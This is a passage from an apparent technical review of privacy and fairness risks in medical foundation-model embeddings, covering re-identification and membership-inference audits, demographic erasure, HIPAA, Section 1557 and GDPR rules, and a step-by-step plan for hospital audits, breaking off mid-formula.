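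Bajar and colleagues tested five frozen general-purpose encoders (networks that turn a scan into an embedding) on two collections of brain MRI scans that none of the encoders had trained on. OASIS-2 covers 150 people, and MIRIAD covers 69 people with up to nine visits each. For each scan, the researchers found the most similar embedding among all the other scans and checked whether it came from the same person. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Separately, they trained a classifier made of many decision trees to predict recorded sex, and they kept each person's scans together in either the training set or the test set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on this task.

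| Encoder | Same person, OASIS-2 | Sex, OASIS-2 | Same person, MIRIAD | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92% | 68% | 99% | 69% |
| DINO-ViT | 82% | 79% | 97% | 87% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66% | 70% | 97% | 78% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 58% | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| SAM-Med3D | 14% | 86% | 78% | 89% |

On OASIS-2, ranking the encoders by how easily a probe predicts sex gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by how easily their embeddings can be matched to a person. Sex was hardest to predict from AnatCL's embeddings, so a hospital that used a sex probe to choose the safest encoder would have picked AnatCL, even though its embeddings were the easiest to match. Embeddings from SAM-Med3D, which its developers trained to outline organs, were the hardest to match and the second easiest to predict sex from.

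Five encoders are too few to show that one risk generally falls as the other rises, but they are enough to show that measuring one doesn't measure the other. Preprocessing may explain part of the pattern. AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR use scans that software has first aligned to a standard brain. This alignment reduces differences in head size, a good clue to sex, but preserves the finer folds and proportions that distinguish one person from another. Bajar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

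The matching rates would fall in a larger population, because a search among a million patients offers many more near matches than a search among 150. The rates do not depend on almost identical repeat scans from a single session, because the researchers removed those from MIRIAD, leaving scans of each person taken weeks to years apart. A simple baseline using 15 anatomical measurements from each scan matched 75% of OASIS-2 scans to the right person. Much of the risk therefore comes from brain anatomy, which an encoder can preserve without being trained to recognise people.

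### Membership inference, one patient at a time

An outsider must already hold a patient's record to carry out a membership inference attack. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the researcher Moritz Knolle gives a hypothetical example of the harm. A former cancer patient once allowed researchers to use their data. Years later, an insurer learns that the data helped train a tumour model and charges the patient a higher premium.

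Knolle and colleagues measured this risk for individual patients. Their seven datasets cover chest X-rays (two collections), mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, heart recordings and emergency department records. For each dataset the audit ran as follows:

1. Train 200 models, each on a random half of the patients.
2. For every record, collect the confidence that each model gives to the correct answer. About 100 of the models trained on the record and about 100 did not.
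3. Compare the two sets of confidence values. If the models that trained on the record are clearly more confident, an attacker can tell that it was in the training data.
4. Give each patient the highest score among their records, since exposing one record is enough to expose the patient.

If both sets of values follow bell curves, the attack's AUROC for a record is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

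Here $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence values from models that trained on the record, $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ are the same for models that did not, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.5, the AUROC is 0.64. If the means differ by 3, it is 0.98, and the attacker will rarely be wrong.

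Earlier audits usually trained one model and reported a single score over all records. That average can hide severe privacy risks for a few patients. If an attack always works on 1% of patients and does no better than chance on the rest, the mean AUROC is only 0.505. Knolle and colleagues found a similar pattern. In all seven datasets, attacks did little better than guessing on average, but a small group of patients was highly exposed.

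The 200 models are an auditing tool, and a real attacker would have fewer. When the researchers attacked two public chest X-ray models, they used a single downloaded reference model and got AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the non-members came from a different hospital than the members, and a model is often more confident on images from its own hospital, even ones it never trained on. Part of each score may therefore come from recognising the hospital.

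In the emergency data, some patients remained highly exposed to an attacker who knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues then compared the make-up of the most exposed 1% of records with that of the whole dataset. If exposure were unrelated to group, this set would contain 1% of each group's records. In the emergency data, it contained about 1.3% of Black patients' records and 2.3% of records from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. In the mammography data, it contained almost 13% of mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer. The mammography models were trained only to grade breast density and were not given the tumour findings.

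Small groups were generally the most over-represented, possibly because a model can get common cases right by learning a general rule but may fit a rare case only by adjusting to that particular record. Group size correlated weakly to moderately with over-representation, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern. The race comparison for mammograms is also confounded, as the researchers note, because breast density differs between racial groups.

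Larger models exposed more patients. The skin photograph dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each image as a patient. The smallest network had no images with an attack AUROC of 0.95 or higher. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 with a larger network, then 1 in 1,000, and then 1 in 10 with the most accurate one. That last network was also pretrained on 14 million everyday images and used larger pictures, so its size isn't the only difference. On chest X-rays, exposure also grew with network size, but the largest networks were no better at diagnosis.

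Differentially private training reduced every patient's exposure. With very strong protection, though, some patients' exposure exceeded the theoretical limit, because the guarantee covered single records and these patients had contributed several. The researchers therefore recommend guarantees that cover all of a patient's records.

### Encoding strength and exposure

Askari and Golnari tested whether the patients whose demographics a model encodes most strongly are also the most exposed to privacy attacks. They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and computed embeddings with frozen encoders. They used BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text, and RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays, on both datasets. They used DINOv2, trained on everyday images, only on CheXpert.

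They trained small disease classifiers, called heads, on the embeddings. Each head was either a single linear layer or a network with one hidden layer. For each configuration they trained 200 heads, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and computed every patient's exposure as Knolle and colleagues had. They also fitted linear probes for sex, race and age group. A patient's encoding score was the probability the probe gave the patient's true group, adjusted for how common the group was.

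Every patient then had an exposure score and an encoding score for each attribute. The researchers wanted to know whether the two were related, and expected that they might not be. An ordinary significance test can't show that two scores are unrelated. If a study of 100 patients finds a correlation of 0.03, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.23. The result isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a true correlation of 0.2.

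Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim that there is no meaningful association. Researchers choose the largest association they would regard as negligible, and they accept the claim only if the entire confidence interval lies inside that margin. With 10,500 patients, a correlation of 0.03 has a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.05. The correlation is statistically significant, but with a margin of 0.1 it is also equivalent to zero.

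Askari and Golnari required the confidence interval for the rank correlation to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The encoding score also had to explain less than one additional percentage point of the variation in exposure when added to a regression, even at the upper end of that estimate's confidence interval. The regression already included the patient's number of images, number of findings and group size, and how isolated the patient's embedding was from others.

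On CheXpert, all 72 correlations, from 24 sets of heads and three attributes, met both conditions. No correlation exceeded 0.035 in either direction, and no confidence interval extended beyond 0.056. On the NIH data, 22 of 28 correlations met the first condition. The six exceptions were all for age in the hidden-layer heads trained longest. They ranged from −0.145 to −0.088, so patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed.

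The 72 tests are strong evidence against a link across patients, but they share the same patients, so they aren't 72 separate confirmations. The evidence is also limited because the encoding scores come from linear probes. On RAD-DINO the probe for sex had an AUROC of 1.00, which leaves almost no real variation between patients to correlate with anything. The result is consistent with the group differences in the larger audit. Patients from a small group can be more exposed because few others resemble them, whether or not a probe can easily identify the group.

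### What raised the exposure

Heads trained on the same frozen embeddings can leak little or a great deal. The table shows results for RAD-DINO on CheXpert from one random seed. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Head | Epochs | Diagnosis AUROC | Attack AUROC | Patients with attack AUROC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.0% |
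| 64 hidden units | 30 | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.0% |
| 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

Every row uses the same embeddings, so the demographic probe scores are the same throughout (0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex), but the attack AUROC ranges from 0.552 to 0.907. Averaged over three seeds, it was 0.694 for the linear head and 0.907 for the large head with 30 epochs. The extra training did not improve diagnosis, so in this case a developer could avoid most of the exposure by stopping early, with no loss in diagnostic performance. With BiomedCLIP on the NIH data, stopping early lowered diagnosis AUROC by about 0.02.

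The comparison between encoders was less clear. RAD-DINO encoded demographics most strongly and leaked most, followed on both measures by DINOv2 and then BiomedCLIP. Two rankings of three encoders would match by chance one time in six, and Askari and Golnari suggest that a richer embedding may simply make both tasks easier.

Within a model, the most exposed patients tended to have many findings, rare findings, or embeddings far from other patients', but these features left most of the variation in exposure unexplained. Patients with more images appeared much more exposed when the researchers took each patient's highest score, since more images give more chances for one high score. The difference mostly vanished when they averaged each patient's scores instead. The same caution applies to the patient-level scores of Knolle and colleagues, although an attacker who holds all of a patient's images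 does have all those chances.

### Erasing demographics

Askari and Golnari also used LEACE to remove the linear signal for sex, race and age from the CheXpert embeddings, then retrained all the heads and repeated the audit. Exposure hardly changed. The attack AUROC went from 0.694 to 0.695 for the linear RAD-DINO head and from 0.907 to 0.913 for the large one. For BiomedCLIP, it stayed at 0.568 with a linear head and went from 0.698 to 0.700 with a large one. The erasure was incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict sex from the erased RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994. The experiment shows that removing linear demographic information doesn't protect membership, but it didn't test a more thorough erasure. There is little reason to expect that to help much, because erasure deletes only a few of the 512 or 768 directions, and the rest can still be used to distinguish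 individual patients.

Erasure did change the errors in diagnosis. The researchers compared each age group's underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the model labels "no finding", with that of the largest group. With large heads on BiomedCLIP, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than the largest group's before erasure and 5.4 points higher afterwards. On RAD-DINO the gap shrank from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Diagnosis AUROC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

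The improvement was larger on BiomedCLIP, which lost more of its age signal. After erasure, a small neural network could predict age group with an AUROC of 0.56 on BiomedCLIP and 0.69 on RAD-DINO. This would be expected if the heads had been using age, but the evidence comes from two encoders and three random seeds. Some gaps also remained after erasure. On BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the reference group to 3.5 points above it.

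The evidence for race is weak. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points on BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. On RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

### Why another study saw no narrowing

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim and colleagues also linearly removed age from frozen embeddings, together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, but the gaps between age groups and between sexes didn't shrink. Both studies included BiomedCLIP. Their results appear to conflict because the two teams measured different things.

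The most important difference is probably the metric. Kim and colleagues compared AUROCs between groups, while Askari and Golnari compared error rates at a fixed threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues found that error rates can differ between groups even when AUROCs don't. If the "no finding" scores of ill patients follow a bell curve and the threshold lies one standard deviation above their average, the model calls 16% of them healthy. Young patients are more often healthy, so the model may learn to raise all their scores by the same amount. If that amount is half a standard deviation, the model calls 31% of ill young patients healthy. This creates a 15-point gap in error rates without changing the AUROC among young patients, and removing age could close it. Kim and colleagues reported the effect of removal only for AUROC, and they left out the "no finding" label, on which Askari and Golnari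 based their result.

The classifiers also differed. One team refitted a logistic regression, while the other got its fairness results from heads with 512 hidden units, which can combine age with other features in ways a linear classifier can't. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation along with age also removed information about disease. That could have worsened results for some groups while the loss of age improved them for others.

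The patients also differ. MIMIC-CXR leans towards intensive care, and CheXpert comes from another hospital. This could matter, because underdiagnosis followed a different pattern across ages in the NIH data, where patients aged 60 to 80 were missed less often than the reference group.

Neither team changed one of these factors at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Neither ran the simple experiment of removing only age from the MIMIC-CXR embeddings and comparing error rates for "no finding" before and after. The two studies largely agree on race. Removing it left the AUROC gap almost unchanged in one, and the change in underdiagnosis was small or uncertain in the other.

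### Records in the foundation model's own training data

Askari and Golnari measured exposure of the patients whose data trained the small head, but embeddings may also expose the patients whose data trained the encoder underneath. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) reports an attack on models of heart recordings that checks how close a person's embedding lies to others. In the two smallest groups of patients, the attack identified training participants almost perfectly when the encoder had been trained contrastively, which pulls altered copies of one recording together and pushes different recordings apart. For encoders trained by filling in hidden parts of a recording, the attack performed close to chance on one of the datasets. The people who were not in the training data came from other datasets, so the near-perfect scores may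 partly reflect differences between recording equipment.

Models that generate text or medical codes may also output a training patient's record. It is hard to tell whether an output comes from memorised records or from medical knowledge. A model that suggests HIV after reading a very low count of certain immune cells is using medical knowledge, but if it suggests HIV for a particular person without any such clue, it may have memorised that person's record.

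*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* tested whether EHRMamba2, a model that continues sequences of medical codes, had memorized patients' diagnoses. The researchers gave it part of a training patient's record, with the sensitive diagnosis removed, and checked whether it generated that diagnosis. For infectious diseases such as HIV, the AUROC was 0.55 when the prompt contained only basic facts such as age and 0.74 when it contained 50 codes. The researchers then changed the patient's age in the prompts that had produced a sensitive diagnosis. A prediction that holds for people of similar age probably reflects a general pattern, but if it vanishes after a small change, the model may have tied the diagnosis to one individual.

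The same researchers trained probes on the model's embeddings to predict the sensitive diagnoses, and the AUROCs stayed around 0.5, or chance. But the model itself predicted these diagnoses well above chance from prompts of the same length, so the information was available somewhere in the model and the probes missed it. Here, as in theory, a failed probe is weak evidence that a model holds no sensitive information.

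*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* found much more leakage in a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, after further training on 378,000 identifiable notes from family practices. When an outsider knew only public facts about a patient, such as age, job and marital status, the model's output revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the outsider knew the patient's name, date of birth, last appointment, doctor and clinic, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These scores count only the outputs that mentioned the condition.

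To separate memorising from guessing, the team ran the same test on similar patients whose notes weren't in the training data, as an imputation baseline. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.22 higher for the training patients on average over six diagnoses, and 0.32 higher for HIV. With public facts alone, there was no difference.

The amount of copied text overstated the harm. With the appointment details, 95.9% of outputs repeated some passage from the patient's notes word for word, but 36% of the repeated tokens were standard phrases such as lists of normal findings. The team also deliberately chose training patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis and kept the names in, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what would be expected from a model trained on de-identified notes.

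## How the law treats inferred race and sex

Under American privacy law, the legality of sharing patient data depends on whether the recipient can work out who the patient is. Sharing data that reveal only that the patient is a woman is usually lawful. European law also restricts data that reveal a person's race or health, sometimes even indirectly, so a transfer of embeddings that is lawful in the United States may be unlawful in the European Union.

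### De-identification under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 limits how American hospitals use and share identifiable health information. A hospital can send it to a vendor that works for the hospital under a suitable contract, but most other sharing needs the patient's authorisation or a specific exception. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains that HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer restricts the use or disclosure of information once it is de-identified.

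Safe Harbor is one of two ways hospitals can de-identify data. It requires them to remove 18 types of identifiers, including names, record numbers, dates more precise than a year and most locations smaller than a state. Hospitals may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. They must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data.

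Race and sex are not on the list, but they help to identify people. Suppose an area has 100,000 residents, about 1,250 of them born in any given year, and a patient's record gives a year of birth and a diagnosis that affects 1 person in 100. About 12 residents share that year of birth and diagnosis, and about 6 of them are also the same sex as the patient. If the record also lists the patient as Asian, and 2% of residents are Asian, the expected number of matches falls to about 0.1, so the patient is probably the only match. An outsider would still need a source that links those facts to a name, but a neighbour or employer may already know enough to recognise the patient.

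An embedding can reveal a patient's race and sex even if the hospital has deleted those columns, although a typical race probe on an X-ray model narrows the search for the patient's identity much less than a strong sex probe does.

It is debatable whether embeddings satisfy Safe Harbor. The identifiers it requires removing include biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and any other unique identifying characteristic. An embedding that matches a person's brain scans across several years, as some did in Bajar and colleagues' study, seems to be one of these. But hospitals have long released X-rays as de-identified, even though a trained network can also match X-rays from the same person.

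The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA. Its main explanation of the de-identification rules, *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), predates the sharing of embeddings. Under that guidance, a hospital doesn't have "actual knowledge" that its data could identify people merely because it has heard of studies that re-identified patients. A hospital that matched its own embeddings to named patients would have a much weaker defence.

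### What an expert would ask about embeddings

The other route is expert determination. An expert with suitable statistical or scientific experience must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis. Physicians Practice, a trade publication, notes that HHS doesn't require the expert to have any particular degree or certification.

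The 2012 guidance sets out several things for the expert to assess, and each has a counterpart for embeddings:

- **Stability.** A birth date stays the same, while a blood glucose reading changes. Brain anatomy changes slowly, so an embedding of a brain scan is closer to the birth date.
- **Availability.** The expert has to consider who holds named data to compare with. A vendor that reads scans for several hospitals may hold named images of the same patients, and if the encoder is public, the vendor can compute matching embeddings.
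- **Distinctiveness.** The guidance cites an estimate that date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half of Americans. With only year of birth, gender and three-digit ZIP code, the estimate falls to 0.04%. For embeddings, the expert needs to know how often the nearest match is correct in a population as large as the vendor's.

A probe contributes to the last of these. If it recovers sex reliably, the expert should treat sex as a column in the shared dataset, even if the hospital has left it out. But the expert would learn more by trying to match embeddings to people and, for clinical notes, by trying to reconstruct the text. Even a sound analysis leaves some risk, which HHS accepts for both routes, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

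HHS announced new Privacy Rule changes in November 2026. They include a 15-day deadline for giving patients their records and new rights to send records to health apps (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). These changes concern patient access and don't help a hospital decide whether an embedding is de-identified.

### The American rule on decision support tools

The law relevant to unfair diagnoses is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, rather than HIPAA. Section 1557 forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, HHS issued a regulation that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical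 decisions. An X-ray classifier clearly qualifies, and a program that summarises notes for a treating doctor probably does.

Hospitals must not discriminate through such tools. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find. A typical example is a kidney function equation that adjusts the result for Black patients. HHS suggested that a hospital could switch to the revised equation, which has no race adjustment.

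An X-ray network takes only the image as input, so it has no race variable. HHS addressed this kind of case in its commentary on the rule in the Federal Register (2024). Hospitals don't have to identify every tool that uses an indirect measure of race or sex, because there are so many possible measures. The ban on discrimination still covers proxies, and HHS told hospitals to be cautious with tools "known to use indirect measures". So a model that infers race and uses it to the patient's disadvantage can violate the rule, even though the hospital had no duty to identify it.

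A successful race probe doesn't establish that a model is such a tool, because it shows that the model encodes race, not that it uses it. A removal experiment that changes the diagnosis, or a clear gap in error rates, is much better evidence. HHS also expects a hospital to consult public sources or ask the developer when it "knows or should know" that a tool could result in discrimination. A hospital whose own audit has found such a gap meets that condition.

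The rule doesn't require hospitals to run probes or any other technical audit. In judging whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts to identify tools, HHS may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. HHS would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small practice.

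### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The decision-tool rule is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The decision-tool rule isn't among the affected provisions listed in an HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026), which confirms that all other provisions remain in force.

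Enforcement is less certain. Before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that HHS's intentions had become less clear after a large reorganisation. Two changes in 2026 have made the rule harder to rely on.

The first affects what hospitals can find out. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, validation and known risks. HHS had expected hospitals to use this information to learn whether a tool relied on race or sex. In October 2026, HHS finalised a rule called HTI-5 that drops the requirement (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) calls the disclosures "model cards".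 Most of HTI-5 takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). After that, a hospital will often have to ask the developer for this information or run its own tests.

The other change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes. In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact liability" under its Title VI regulations. Such liability had allowed HHS to act against a policy that harmed one racial group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit care providers for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI.

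Section 1557 is a separate law, but it takes its race protection and enforcement procedures from Title VI. HHS may therefore be unwilling to act on a race gap in an X-ray model without evidence of intent, although the text of the decision-tool rule hasn't changed. Protection against sex and age discrimination comes from other statutes, so the July rule doesn't directly affect sex or age gaps.

The July rule may also make it riskier for a developer to set a different threshold for each racial group, which could narrow many of the race gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found. Such thresholds openly base decisions on race, and HHS justified the rule partly by the need to stop hospitals from making race-based decisions to avoid enforcement. Retraining or recalibrating the model without using race at the point of care would be easier to defend.

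### Sensitive data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 bans the processing of especially sensitive personal data unless an exemption applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or certain research. The sensitive categories include data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, but a hospital that discloses a patient's sex must still follow the GDPR's ordinary rules.

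The Court of Justice of the EU has read the Article 9 list broadly. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania objected to a law under which officials would publish his declaration of private interests, including his partner's name, online. Names aren't on the list, but readers could deduce his sexual orientation from his partner's name. The Court held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data.

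Two later rulings matter for probes, which are often wrong and which a hospital may never intend anyone to run. In C-252/21 (2023), about Meta's collection of browsing data, the Court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct or the company wanted it. In C-21/23 (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the medicines might be for somebody else, because a probable conclusion about the customer's health is enough.

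On this reasoning, an embedding that lets a recipient predict a patient's race could count as data revealing racial origin. The main objection is that almost anything would then be sensitive, since people can guess ethnicity from surnames and photographs. Under the GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, photographs aren't automatically sensitive. None of these three cases involved embeddings, so it is uncertain how well a probe would have to predict race for an embedding to count, though an AUROC of 0.78 makes a weaker case than 0.99.

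This dispute matters less than it seems for most clinical embeddings, because an embedding of an identifiable patient's X-ray is already health data. The hospital needs an Article 9 exemption even if no probe can predict race. Inferred race matters more under another GDPR principle, which requires the hospital to show that it shares no more data than the purpose requires. If removing race information barely reduces a disease classifier's performance, as Kim and colleagues found, the hospital will find it harder to justify keeping that information.

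### When embeddings and models are anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. To decide whether data are anonymous, a hospital must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the patient. In September 2025, the Court held in C-413/23 P that data without names can be personal for the organisation that holds the key linking them to people, but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. A hospital that can trace each embedding to a chart must therefore treat the embeddings as personal data. Whether the vendor must do so depends on what else it can obtain, such as named scans and a copy of the encoder.

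Whether a trained model is anonymous is a separate question, because the model contains no list of patients. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries must both be insignificant for every person whose data trained it. The Board listed tests that could support a claim of anonymity, including tests of resistance to attribute inference, membership inference and reconstruction of the training data.

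The standard must hold "for every person", so a low average attack score is not enough if a few patients are highly exposed, as Knolle and colleagues found in medical models. A race or sex probe on new patients contributes little here, because it shows that X-rays in general reveal sex, which is not information about any individual in the training set.

The opinion concerns models, so a hospital can't use it to declare embeddings anonymous. Each embedding describes one patient, and the hospital has to assess whether someone could link it to that patient. Embeddings could plausibly remain personal data even if the developer shows that the model that produced them is anonymous.

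### The auditor needs the data the law protects

An auditor needs to know patients' race to test whether a model encodes race or treats racial groups unequally. American hospitals usually record race and can use it to check the quality of their own care. Many European hospitals don't record it, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts those that do.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a narrow exception. Article 10(5) lets the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device is generally high-risk. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has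 corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

As written in 2024, the exception in Article 10(5) covers developers but not a hospital that audits a model it has bought. Its ban on access by other parties also makes hiring an outside auditor awkward. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which would extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk, and would relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026 that restored "strictly necessary", and they planned to adopt it formally before August. A hospital should check the current text in the EU's Official Journal before relying on the wider permission.

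Under either version, the purpose must be to find and correct bias. A hospital that fits a race probe to learn what a vendor could infer from its embeddings is testing for a privacy leak, so it would probably need a different basis for using the race labels, such as the research exemption or the patients' explicit consent.

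## How to design, read and report an audit

A tester who picks the vector, the race categories and the passing score after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion, so a hospital should write the whole plan before fitting a probe. The plan has eight steps.

### Step 1: Name who will hold the vector and what they know

He and colleagues list three parties and what each has: the hospital, a recipient who uses the embeddings as agreed, and an attacker who wants the sensitive attribute. Their attacker already knows the attribute for some of the released patients and can train a probe on them. A partner hospital would be in this position if some of its patients were in the dataset. A vendor without such patients would have to train on public X-rays, which usually works less well.

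They also give the attacker the diagnosis, even if the hospital doesn't plan to send it, so that the test doesn't underestimate the leak. If everyone who can read the vector can also open the patient's chart, the hospital can skip the privacy tests and run only the fairness tests.

### Step 2: Choose the attributes and check the labels

For privacy, the hospital should test for any information that would harm patients if it got out, including past treatments. For fairness, Kim and colleagues' *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* suggests starting with the attributes most strongly associated with the disease among local patients. The strength of the association should only set the order of testing, because sex and race can matter even when it is weak.

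Race labels contain errors, and these change the score in a predictable way. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients listed as Black who are Black by their own account, and $\pi'$ the share of patients listed as something else who are Black. If the errors are unrelated to the images, a result by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, implies that

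$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\pi - \pi')\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In one of the three health systems that Freed and colleagues surveyed, parents confirmed the recorded race of 97% of the children listed as Black. Parents also described 10% of the children listed under another race as Black. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.76 against these records. Another 91 children had no race on file, and 47 of them were Black. If the health system counted all 91 as "not Black", the score would fall to 0.73.

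The same factor, $\pi - \pi'$, shrinks differences in error rates between groups. With these records, a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 8.7 points, or 7.8 if missing entries were counted as "not Black". The formula fails if clerks guessed race by looking at the patient, because the errors in recorded race then depend on appearance, which an image may also show.

Leaving out patients with no recorded race can bias the result, and so can guessing their race, as *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* notes. The hospital should report how many patients have no recorded race and check whether the conclusion changes when it handles them differently.

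Merging categories can hide a leak. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reduced 33 race entries in MIMIC-IV to five groups, mostly by taking the first word of each. The AUROC for two merged groups is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by group size. If a probe scores 0.80 for one group and 0.50 for the other, and the first makes up 70% of the merged group, the merged score is 0.71.

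Accuracy also differs a lot between hospitals, according to *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, so a published error rate can't replace a local check. Asking 300 patients would measure a 10% error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

### Step 3: Split by patient and test at a second hospital

All of a patient's scans must stay on one side of the split. If the hospital plans to erase an attribute, it needs separate patients for fitting the eraser, fitting the probes and running the final test. He et al. point out that after LEACE, a linear probe fitted and tested on the eraser's own patients scores exactly 0.5 by construction. That score doesn't show whether a linear probe could recover the attribute in other patients.

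Testing the probe at a second hospital shows whether it depends on local scanners or writing habits. Public datasets are convenient for this, but the encoder may have been trained on them, and its embeddings of training images may not be typical. For example, RAD-DINO's training data include CheXpert, so Askari and Golnari treated its CheXpert results as an upper bound. A hospital's unpublished X-rays rarely have this problem.

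### Step 4: Probe the exact vector that leaves

The hospital should test the vector it will store or send, after any averaging, rounding or erasure. If the partner will be able to tell which scans come from the same patient, the hospital should also test the average of those scans' embeddings, because the partner can compute it. Leaving out the patient number may not stop the partner from grouping the scans, since Bajar and colleagues could match scans using the embeddings alone.

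For privacy, the strongest probe matters, and the hospital should report results for each type of probe separately. He and colleagues used a rule that chose between a logistic regression and a small neural network. The rule had little data to choose on and sometimes picked the weaker probe. For two encoders, the reported within-diagnosis scores were 0.671 and 0.648, but the neural network alone scored 0.723 and 0.731.

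### Step 5: Add four comparisons

- **An untrained network of the same design** shows how much of the signal survives any conversion of the image into numbers.
- **A network trained on everyday photographs** shows whether medical training added anything.
- **A classifier given only the diagnosis, and any other facts the partner will receive,** shows what the partner could guess without the embedding.
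- **A network trained on the original images to predict the attribute** shows how much information the hospital withholds by sending embeddings instead of images.

The first two help to explain the model, but they don't change the privacy result.

### Step 6: Score within each diagnosis and give intervals

A within-diagnosis score needs more patients than an overall one. Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen (2025), in *powerROC*, give a formula for the variance of an AUROC $\theta$. Suppose the test includes $n_1$ patients from the group and $n_0$ others, which makes $N$ in all. With $u = \theta(1-\theta)$, the formula simplifies to

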